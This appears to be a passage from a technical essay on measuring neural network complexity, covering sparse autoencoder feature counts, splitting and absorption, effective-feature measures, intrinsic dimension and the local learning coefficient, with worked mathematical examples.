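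In another experiment relevant to the size view, they added spare neurons to the evolved networks, with outgoing connections so weak that the picture didn't change at first. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during retraining. They attribute this to training turning the spare neurons into new features that didn't follow the existing organisation. On this account, extra width gives a network more opportunity to become fractured.

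### From skulls to language models

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may also be fractured, and that this could limit how well they generalise, create and keep learning. Much of their evidence comes from the models' behaviour. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. They concluded that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 got such sums right, which could mean it had learned one general procedure or just that its separate procedures covered more cases.

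Three trials per question is very little evidence, and a single adding procedure could fail in the same way if the model misread the sentence about animals. Studies of models' internals are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The transformer tracked the board with many narrow rules, each for a few particular squares, where a person would use one general rule.

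The skull may be a poor guide to language models because all of its pixels were in the training data, so a network that handled the left and right sides separately did no worse for it. A language model has to process sentences it has never seen, so it benefits more from a procedure that works in every case. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that a network trained on many different skulls might at some point start to represent symmetry once for all of them, but they left that experiment to future work.

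### Fitting the data without learning features

The size of the starting weights gives a cleaner demonstration that training matters, because the architecture, the data and the training algorithm can all stay the same. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights and $\Delta$ the change that training makes to them. If the change is small enough, the output for an input $x$ is close to

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\Delta .$$

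The gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. It depends on the input and the starting weights, but not on the weight change $\Delta$. In the lazy regime, the weights move so little that training only sets how to combine responses the random network already had. In the feature-learning regime, the weights move far enough to change the responses themselves.

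Large starting weights make a network lazy, meaning that its weights change little during training relative to their starting size. In a network with two layers of weights, the output depends on products of two weights, so multiplying all weights by $s$ makes the output $s$ times as sensitive to each one. Each weight then has to change only about $1/s$ as much to fit the data. Since the weights are also $s$ times larger, the relative change shrinks as $1/s^2$.

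We can work this out exactly for a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden neurons without a ReLU. At the start, both neurons have input weights $(0, s)$, so they respond only to $x_2$. Their output weights are $s$ and $-s$, so their contributions cancel and the network outputs zero for any $s$. The task is to output $x_1$, and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance.

If gradient descent takes very small steps, the first neuron's input weights become $(p, s)$ and its output weight becomes $v$. The second neuron ends up with $(-p, s)$ and $-v$. The output is then $2vp\,x_1$, so training is finished when $2vp = 1$. During training, $v$ grows at a rate proportional to $p$ and $p$ at the same rate times $v/p$, which keeps $v^2 - p^2$ at its starting value of $s^2$. Solving the two equations gives

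$$p^2 = \frac{\sqrt{s^4+1}-s^2}{2}.$$

Both networks output exactly $x_1$ for every input. For $s = 10$, $p$ is 0.05 and the direction each neuron responds to turns by only 0.3 degrees, so the neurons still respond almost entirely to $x_2$, and the output comes from a tiny difference between them. For $s = 0.1$, $p$ is 0.70 and the direction turns by 82 degrees, so the neurons learn to respond mainly to $x_1$.

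Chizat, Oyallon and Bach described this effect of scale in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2019) and trained wide image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. One network classified about 90% of new images correctly after normal training, but only about 62% when trained in the lazy regime. The lazy version also fitted its training images poorly, so the gap may partly reflect slow training. Either way, networks that perform well in practice usually learn features.

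Width can have the same effect as large starting weights. With the usual scaling, a network much wider than its number of training examples fits them with almost no movement of its weights. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) analysed networks with one hidden layer mathematically and calculated the distance between the average activations for two classes, using 1,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Training leaves this distance unchanged in the limit of infinite width, but changes it in a way that depends on the labels when the width is comparable to the number of examples.

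The network's average predictions have the same mathematical form in both regimes, apart from a rescaling, so an auditor may not be able to tell from the predictions alone whether a network has learned features. But an auditor who knows the width, the number of examples and the scale of the starting weights can tell roughly which regime to expect, so this part of the training view is quite compatible with predicting complexity.

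### Equally accurate, unequally represented

Even when a network learns several features equally well, it can represent some much more strongly than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a particular input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on.

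The networks learned both features and computed them perfectly on new inputs. Yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. A plot of the activations along their two main directions showed two clusters that corresponded to the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the networks had learned it, especially while they were learning the hard one.

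Simplicity and the order of learning both contribute to this bias. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Some of the remaining gap arose because there are many ways to compute a hard feature. The four inputs have 16 possible combinations, and a network can represent these as well as the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from all 16 combinations.

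A feature's frequency also mattered. In data with two easy and two hard features, features present in 10% of examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them.

This is a problem for complexity measurements that rely on variance, including the dimension counts in the belief-state experiments. Suppose one feature moves the activations by $\pm 1$ along one direction and another moves them by $\pm 0.1$ along a second. A decoder can read both perfectly if there is no noise, but the second feature accounts for only 1% of the variance. Counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance would therefore give one instead of two.

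### Neurons that become mixed by chance

The random starting weights can also cause one neuron to represent two unrelated features, even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity. They studied it in a small network that reconstructs features, with one feature active at a time and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights.

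Early in training, the reconstruction task increases each of a feature's weights in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. As a result, only the largest weight remains and the others fall to zero. Each feature ends up on the neuron where its initial weight happened to be largest.

Two features sometimes share a neuron. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs should do so. Training separates a pair whose weights have the same sign, because the features interfere, but not a pair whose weights have opposite signs, because the ReLU removes the interference. About half of the pairs should therefore remain, leaving two or three mixed neurons in a layer where roughly 900 are unused.

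Random starting weights don't always make a total unpredictable. Nobody could say in advance which features will share a neuron, but the expected number of shared neurons can be calculated from the number of features and the network's width.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared picture of the world behind the data. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models. If chance and the details of training were decisive, separately trained networks should have little in common.

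The agreement was still modest, at most 0.16 on a scale where 1 means that every item has the same nearest neighbours in both models. That is far more than chance would produce, but most neighbours differed. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared individual neurons across five copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. Only 1 to 5% of the neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies. This doesn't rule out shared features, because each copy could store the same features along different directions.

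Later results are mixed. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated the vectors one model assigns to texts into another model's vectors, without any examples of matching pairs. This could work only if the two sets of vectors had similar shapes. But Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, though models still agreed on which items are neighbours.

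*Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) reports a result that seems to go against convergence. On a 100-class image dataset, the representations produced by gradient descent stayed at a cosine distance of nearly 1 from those found by a separate search, about as far apart as unrelated vectors. This is weak evidence, because two networks with the same features in different neurons could also be that far apart.

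The earlier experiments on data fit the idea that some properties converge across networks. Transformers of very different widths used nearly the same number of dimensions for the same set of random processes, and several language models arrange the months in a circle. Other properties vary. Small networks can learn two different algorithms for the same addition task, and sparse autoencoders trained on the same network learn partly different dictionaries when their starting weights differ.

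Convergence and fracture can also occur together. Comparisons between models usually measure how a layer arranges its inputs, whereas fracture concerns how many separate mechanisms produce that arrangement. The two skull networks produce almost identical outputs, so comparing their last layers would suggest that they are the same.

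## Counting features with sparse autoencoders

To tell whether one trained network has more features than another, researchers need a way to count features that nobody chose in advance. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations from a large dictionary of candidate features called latents. Researchers choose the number of latents before training the autoencoder, so that number doesn't measure how many features the network has.

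### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be a layer's activations for one input. An autoencoder with $D$ latents first computes how active each latent is, and then rebuilds $x$ from the result:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat x = W_D\,z + b_D .$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each latent has a column in $W_D$, which is its direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the latents' values. Training uses activations from many inputs and minimises the average of

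$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that only a few latents are active for any one input. A larger $\lambda$ allows more error in exchange for fewer active latents. Making the latents' values small and the columns of $W_D$ long would reduce the activity penalty without making fewer latents active, so researchers fix the columns' lengths or include them in the penalty. A common variant called TopK drops the activity penalty, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

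No term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss depends on how many features the network really has. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by giving each activation vector its own entry. It would have as many latents as there are different activation vectors, and we would learn nothing about the network from them.

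In the best-known early example on a large model, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that none of them became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or word fragments). That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents for the same layer. The number of live latents therefore still depends on the dictionary size the researchers choose, so it isn't a count of the layer's features.

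The largest dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. They also checked several hundred chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and usually found latents for the common ones but not the rare ones. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

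A concept without its own latent may still be present in the activations. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state together identify New York City. Anyone counting features must then decide whether New York City is a third feature or a combination of the two.

### Splitting and absorption

The smallest of the three dictionaries had a latent for San Francisco. The middle one had two related latents in its place, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. Other latents in the larger dictionaries seemed to be new, such as a group about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest one. Enlarging a dictionary therefore seems both to split existing latents and to add missing ones, and the total number of latents doesn't show how much of the growth comes from each.

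In a related problem called feature absorption, a broad latent fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a narrower latent already includes the broad feature. Suppose the network represents "mammal" and "pig" along perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about pigs activates both features. With a separate latent for each feature, the two values add up to 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with a value of $\sqrt 2$, about 1.41. This reduces the penalty, so training favours a pig latent that includes "mammal" and a mammal latent that does not activate on pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a latent for words beginning with S might activate on 95% of such words but miss an arbitrary 5%, which other latents have absorbed.

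Tests of autoencoder quality by Karvonen and colleagues did not show that one dictionary size was clearly right. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better, and written descriptions of their latents were better at predicting when those latents were active. But absorption got worse as dictionaries grew in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow latents together.

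Most designs also became worse at isolating concepts as their dictionaries grew. One test uses a classifier that has learned to confuse people's professions with their gender. The researchers delete the few latents most closely related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Deleting the same number of latents usually helped less with larger dictionaries, and varying the number didn't remove the decline. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting had spread the concept of gender over too many latents. The best size therefore depends on the test, so an auditor has no reason to treat any of the three sizes as the number of features in Gemma.

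### Different runs, different dictionaries

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different latents. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which autoencoders with the same design and data, but different random starting weights, shared as little as 30% of their latents. If most latents depend on the starting weights, they are a poor basis for listing the network's own features.

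Song and colleagues argue that much of this instability is avoidable. They paired the latents of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the paired directions. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical except for the order and sign of their entries. TopK autoencoders trained on a language model's activations scored about 0.80, which can't be compared directly with the 30% because that figure is a share of latents, not an average similarity. In an artificial test with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time, the TopK dictionaries matched the true features with a score of 0.97, while the standard design scored 0.63.

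In that test, Song and colleagues gave the autoencoder 16 latents and let three be active, so they had already supplied the number that a count is meant to find. They also cite a theorem that two dictionaries that reconstruct the same data perfectly must be identical, except for the order and scale of their entries, if the data contain enough suitable examples. For $D$ latents with $k$ active, the theorem uses $k\binom{D}{k}^2$ examples. That is 940,800 for the artificial test and roughly $10^{200}$ for 16,000 latents with 32 active, so the theorem can't explain any agreement between dictionaries of real models.

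The tests that make latents look meaningful are also open to doubt. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values, and these scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Heap and colleagues found a similar problem with random networks, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and a nearly random dictionary. Counting only the latents that score well therefore doesn't give the number of features either. The result may also help explain why runs disagree, since if directions near the random start do almost as well as any others, training does little to bring two dictionaries together.

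### The case for a true count

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best argument that a true count exists. It assumes that a model's activations are sums of $M$ feature directions, with at most $K$ features active for any input. It calls these features atoms. It also assumes that the activations determine the atoms' values, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs at many different strengths.

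They then proved that any other dictionary of this kind that reproduces all the activations needs at least $K$ active entries for some inputs, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer than $M$ entries. To illustrate this, they describe a person who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second word that means "without the sidewalk", so the vocabulary and the description each contain two words. With separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk", the vocabulary is the same size, but describing a lone tree takes only one word.

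If real activations were like this, $M$ would be the true count. Peng and colleagues next asked what a dictionary with only $m$ entries learns when $m$ is smaller than $M$. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from the most common to the rarest. The dictionary is certain to contain a close copy of atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M),$$

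where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. The sum on the right measures how much of the data involves atoms that don't fit. As $m$ grows, this sum shrinks and more atoms meet the condition, so larger dictionaries recover a growing list of atoms that starts with the most common. The researchers call this the recovery principle. It requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, and that the number of active latents is right.

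The guarantee is weak. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the sum is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the condition holds for about the first $\sqrt{m/C}$ atoms. Even with $C = 1$, the theorem would guarantee the recovery of only 362 atoms by a dictionary with 131,072 entries. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

According to the theory, a dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries captures only the most common features, so dictionary size is not a count of features. The theory also implies that different dictionaries should agree on those common features, and we can test this without knowing any of the atoms.

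### Three tests of atomic features

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The vectors have 3,072 dimensions in Google's gemini-embedding-2 and 4,096 in llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They used 90 million texts to train TopK autoencoders in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents.

One prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary have a counterpart in every larger one. The researchers counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. Of the 4,096 latents in the fourth-smallest dictionary, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory implies.

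This threshold doesn't exclude splitting. A direction halfway between "mammal" and "pig" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "mammal", so it would count as a match. A better check is whether the two latents are active for the same texts. If the new latent is active for only a tenth of the texts that activated the old one, their correlation is about 0.3. At a minimum correlation of 0.7, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents still persisted. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger dictionaries just split every feature into narrower ones.

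The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different data share the features common in both datasets. The researchers trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on five collections of texts, including one built from Wikipedia and one without any Wikipedia data. In each comparison, between 26% and 59% of the latents had a match, and the rest did not. As a baseline, the researchers used principal component analysis, whose directions matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in about 1%. Similarity between the collections alone is therefore unlikely to explain the shared latents.

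The prediction that differs most from the usual picture of splitting is that a big enough dictionary contains both broad and narrow features. Peng and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the best single latent picked out each category in labelled examples of cities, biological species, and words with the same first letters. On average, the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents did best at every level, from the broadest categories to the narrowest.

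For some categories, the broad latent disappeared and then came back as the dictionary grew. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent responded to nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent still responded to every word beginning with "ah", but to only 24% of those beginning with "ab" and 34% of those beginning with "ap", while separate latents covered the rest. With 131,072, a single latent again responded to at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrower latents. According to the researchers, a medium-sized dictionary has room for one latent per subcategory but not for the broad category as well, so each latent mixes the broad category with one subcategory. A larger dictionary has room for all of them.

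However, the larger dictionaries in this test could also use more latents at once, up to 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller ones use 128 too, the dip disappeared. This suggests that the limit on active latents caused the splitting more than the dictionary size did. The result also fits the pig example, where merging two features helps only because activity is penalized.

These results seem to contradict Karvonen and colleagues' finding that absorption increases as dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Peng and colleagues could reply that those dictionaries were still in the middle range, or that they allowed too few active latents. They make a similar argument about Anthropic's dictionaries, where San Francisco was still split even with 34 million latents. But the theory doesn't specify in advance how large a dictionary must be, or how many latents should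 be active, before a lost parent returns, so almost any observation of splitting can be attributed to the wrong settings.

The evidence so far also comes only from embedding models, and the researchers propose testing the residual stream of language models next. They suggest that different models might share the same atoms. In a comparison of the two largest dictionaries, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents matched between Gemini and Nemotron at a correlation of 0.7, and 27,000 at 0.5. So there is good evidence for a stable set of common features within each model, but much less for a complete list, and none of these tests gives a value for $M$.

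### Weighting latents by how much the network uses them

A different approach gives up the idea that every latent counts as one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent $i$ a share $q_i$, and the shares add up to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of their entropy, and dividing it by the layer's width $N$ gives the measure of superposition:

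$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and its autoencoder has four latents, with total activities of 8, 4, 2 and 2. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy is $1.75 \ln 2$, so $F$ is $2^{1.75}$, or about 3.4 effective features, and $\psi$ is about 1.7. The result depends on how evenly the latents share the activity:

| Shares of activity | Effective features $F$ | $F$ per neuron |
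|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |

An advantage of this measure is that dead latents add nothing and those with very little activity add very little. But when the most active latent in the second row splits into two equal halves, as in the last row, the count rises from 3.4 to 4.8 although the network hasn't changed.

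Bereska and colleagues interpret $F$ as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and a value of $\psi$ above 1 as superposition. Their interpretation of $F$ can't be literally true. In the third row, $F$ is only 1.2, but four features that vary independently need four directions at right angles to avoid all interference, even if three of them are rarely active. The measure therefore discounts rare features, which are the ones that networks in the toy models stored in superposition.

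$\psi$ did well as a relative measure in a test with known features. Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks that squeezed 20 features into 5 neurons, and varied how rare the features were. They compared $\psi$ calculated from an autoencoder's latents with $\psi$ calculated directly from the networks' weights, and found a correlation of 0.94, which shows that the two rise and fall together but not that their values match.

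To test whether the count depends on dictionary size, they used a network with 64 hidden neurons that performed three tasks. For each task, it computed whether an odd number of four particular input bits were on. They trained autoencoders with between 32 and 1,024 latents on the hidden layer, using different values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 or somewhat above, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets shorter.

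So the count can be stable, but only if the penalty is suitable, and the toy task was simple enough to show which penalties were. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that changing the autoencoder's settings shifts all the counts, and they recommend comparing networks only under identical settings. Identical settings may still not be enough to compare models of different sizes, since a penalty strong enough for one network could be too weak for another. For a layer with about 21,000 active latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model, their paper reports 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another.

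With the settings fixed, the count gives some evidence on the three views. In the task with odd and even bits, dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, cut the count by up to half while the architecture and data stayed the same. In contrast, transformers that reversed short sequences had about 12 effective features, whether the researchers had trained them or compiled them from a written program, and those that sorted sequences had about 10. The compiled program for reversal had 45 dimensions, so in this case the task predicted the count much better than the width did.

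### What the autoencoder trains on

The dictionary also depends on the activations used to train the autoencoder, which can't learn a feature that never appears in them. If a feature is active with probability $p$ and the activations are independent, the probability that it never appears in a sample of $U$ activations is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 10 million activations, this is about 90% for a sample of 1 million and 14% for 20 million. Training on the same sample repeatedly doesn't lower these probabilities.

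*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) measured how much variety an autoencoder needs in its training data. The total number of training examples was fixed while the number of distinct ones varied, using activations from a middle layer of the language model Llama-3.1 8B. With 128 million examples in total, an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents explained 58% of the variance when trained on 1 million distinct activations, repeated, and 64% when all the activations were distinct.

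More variety hardly improved the reconstruction beyond a point that depended on the dictionary's size. In the longest training runs, a dictionary of 16,000 latents needed 20 to 40 million different activations, and each doubling of the dictionary roughly doubled the requirement, up to 160 to 320 million for 128,000 latents. A large dictionary trained on too little data may miss rare features that it has room for. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the poor results of large dictionaries in SAEBench, where even the autoencoders with 65,000 latents were trained on 500 million tokens, well above the 80 to 160 million that Koriagin and colleagues found sufficient for that size on Llama.

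More variety didn't reliably make the latents cleaner either. For dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents, absorption tended to increase with the number of different activations, even as reconstruction improved. Reconstruction also varied with the type of text. With 32,000 latents and the same amount of training, the autoencoder explained 67% of the variance for mathematical text, 68% for ordinary web pages and 72% for Python code. These are single training runs, and Koriagin and colleagues measured the quality of the reconstruction, not the number of features. But Llama's weights were the same throughout, so an autoencoder could find more features after training on more varied text without the network having gained any.

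## Measuring complexity without a list of features

The number of features a sparse autoencoder finds depends on its dictionary size, sparsity penalty and training texts. Researchers can avoid these choices by instead measuring how many independent ways a layer's activations vary, how precisely the weights have to be set, or how deep in the network a particular property becomes readable.

### Intrinsic dimension

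The belief-state experiments counted principal components, the directions needed to account for most of the variance. This count can be much larger than the number of ways the activations can vary, because a curve can bend in many directions. Suppose that one quantity $t$, such as the time of year, determines a layer's 20 activations, which are $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t$ and so on up to $\sin 10t$. If all values of $t$ are equally common, the activations are uncorrelated and each accounts for 5% of the variance, so reaching 95% takes 19 components. The intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally, is only 1, because they all depend on $t$ alone.

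A simple way to estimate it uses each point's distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the volume of a ball of radius $r$ is proportional to $r^d$. If the points are spread evenly in the neighbourhood, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within a distance of $r_2/m$ is therefore $m^{-d}$. With $\mu = r_2/r_1$, this means

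$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

The average of $\ln\mu$ is then $1/d$, which gives the estimate for $N$ points:

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

For example, suppose four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 3.2. The logarithms are 0.10, 0.26, 0.47 and 1.16, which add up to 1.99, so the estimate is 4/1.99, or about 2. In 50 dimensions, half the ratios would be below 1.014, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface.

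The estimate depends on the distance between neighbours. If the activations vary along some direction by much less than this distance, that direction hardly affects the result. Distances between very close neighbours may reflect only noise, while more distant neighbours may lie on a different part of a curved surface. Researchers therefore often repeat the estimate with more distant neighbours and look for a range of distances over which it is stable.

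Even a perfect estimate of the local dimension of a layer's activations wouldn't give the number of features the layer stores. Suppose a layer stores a million features, and each input activates 20 of them at freely varying strengths. With enough samples, a point's closest neighbours would have the same 20 features active, so the cloud of activations would locally have 20 dimensions. The result would be the same if the layer stored only a thousand features.

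### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, measured intrinsic dimension at each layer of six language models (125 million to 13 billion parameters) and three speech models. They gave the language models 10,000 random 20-word passages and recorded the activations at the last token. The dimension tended to rise to a peak in the middle layers, then fall. In Pythia-6.9B, for instance, it peaked at layer 13 of 32.

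Cheng and other collaborators had reported in 2025 that language models build abstract linguistic features in these high-dimensional layers. The new results were consistent with this. Linear probes were best near the peak at detecting changes to a sentence's structure or meaning, such as two neighbouring words swapped or a noun replaced with a random one. Probes for surface properties, such as sentence length, didn't show this pattern.

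The layers near the peak were also the best at predicting brain activity. The researchers fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to brain scans of three people listening to stories, and to recordings from electrodes in nine other people. Across the language models' layers, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and how well a layer predicted brain activity was 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes. How well a layer predicted the next word was less closely related to how well it predicted brain activity.

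The architecture alone doesn't produce the peak. In Pythia-6.9B, it emerged during training, and the dimension generally grew in all layers.

A high intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee abstract content, though. Cheng and colleagues also gave each word a random vector and passed it through fixed random functions. The resulting activations had an intrinsic dimension above 150, but predicted brain activity with a correlation of only about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for model layers of lower dimension. The researchers also trained one speech model to match the activations of the language model Llama-3-8B, and the speech model's middle layers gained semantic content without increasing in intrinsic dimension.

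The pattern across layers also depends on the measure. A linear measure based on how evenly variance is spread over the principal components generally rose through the layers of Pythia-6.9B instead of peaking in the middle.

### A dip in the middle layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found the opposite profile, with intrinsic dimension falling in the middle layers of their main model, Qwen3-8B. They report similar patterns in four other models. They recorded activations while the models answered 50 school mathematics problems, generating at most 30 tokens per problem.

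One test for abstraction used short word patterns. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern, ABBA, with no words in common. A probe was trained to recognise six such patterns in one vocabulary, then tested on another. It worked best when applied to what the middle layers added to the residual stream. The last visible word was harder to recover from those additions. So abstraction increased at about the depth where the dimension fell.

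The estimators probably don't explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues averaged over each point's 20 nearest neighbours, but their formula reduces to the one above when only two are used. Their sample had at most 1,500 points, so 20 neighbours were at least 1.3% of it. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in both Pythia-6.9B, using neighbourhoods of 0.3% of the sample, and Pythia-160M, using 2.6%. Halving or doubling the neighbourhood size moved the peak by at most four layers in any model.

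The data are a more likely reason. Random passages from a large collection of text differ in subject, style and grammar, while answers to school mathematics problems vary much less. The estimator assumes independent points, but those in the second sample are successive tokens from 50 answers, so many of a point's neighbours may come from the same answer.

The two papers also use "abstraction" differently. For Zhang and colleagues, an abstract representation stays the same when the words change. A layer that discards the words and keeps the pattern has fewer ways to vary, so its dimension should fall. Cheng and colleagues looked for layers that contain information about the whole sentence, which can require more dimensions. The residual stream at the last token initially encodes only that token, and later layers add information from the rest of the passage. Abstraction can therefore raise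 or lower the dimension, depending on how much information a layer adds and how much it discards.

This explanation is still a guess, partly because the two papers have no models in common. A direct test would use one model and one estimator on both kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues measured dimension on mathematics answers but abstraction on word patterns, so they didn't show that the same activations became both simpler and more abstract. Until someone runs such tests, a dimension profile is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs produced it.

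### The local learning coefficient

Another approach measures the weights instead of the activations. If a network works equally well over a large range of weights, approximate weights are enough to describe it. In this sense, it is simpler than a network whose weights must all be exact.

Let $w^*$ be weights at a minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. For small $\varepsilon$, this volume shrinks roughly as

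$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (The exact formula can also include a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which matters less.)

If a model has a single weight $w$ and its excess loss is $w^2$, the allowed values lie between $-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This interval has length $2\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises like this in $d$ independent directions, the lengths multiply and the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. The LLC is then half the number of parameters. Neural networks usually have a smaller LLC, because some changes to their weights don't affect the output.

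We can see this in a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that outputs $a\tanh(bx)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that passes through zero. Suppose first that the correct output is $\tanh(x)$, so that $a = b = 1$ is a minimum. Any small change to the two weights changes the output. The allowed region is a small ellipse whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, half the parameter count.

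Now suppose the correct output is always zero. The network is right if either weight is zero, whatever the other one is. For small $b$ and inputs with a mean square of 1, the excess loss is about $a^2b^2$, so the allowed region is a cross where $|ab| \le \sqrt\varepsilon$. If we use this approximation for all weights between −1 and 1, the area is

$$4\sqrt\varepsilon\,\left(1 + \tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\right),$$

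so $\lambda$ is only 1/2. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the cross has an area of about 0.22, while a circle with $a^2 + b^2 \le \varepsilon$ has an area of about 0.0003. The architecture is the same in both cases, and the data alone change the LLC.

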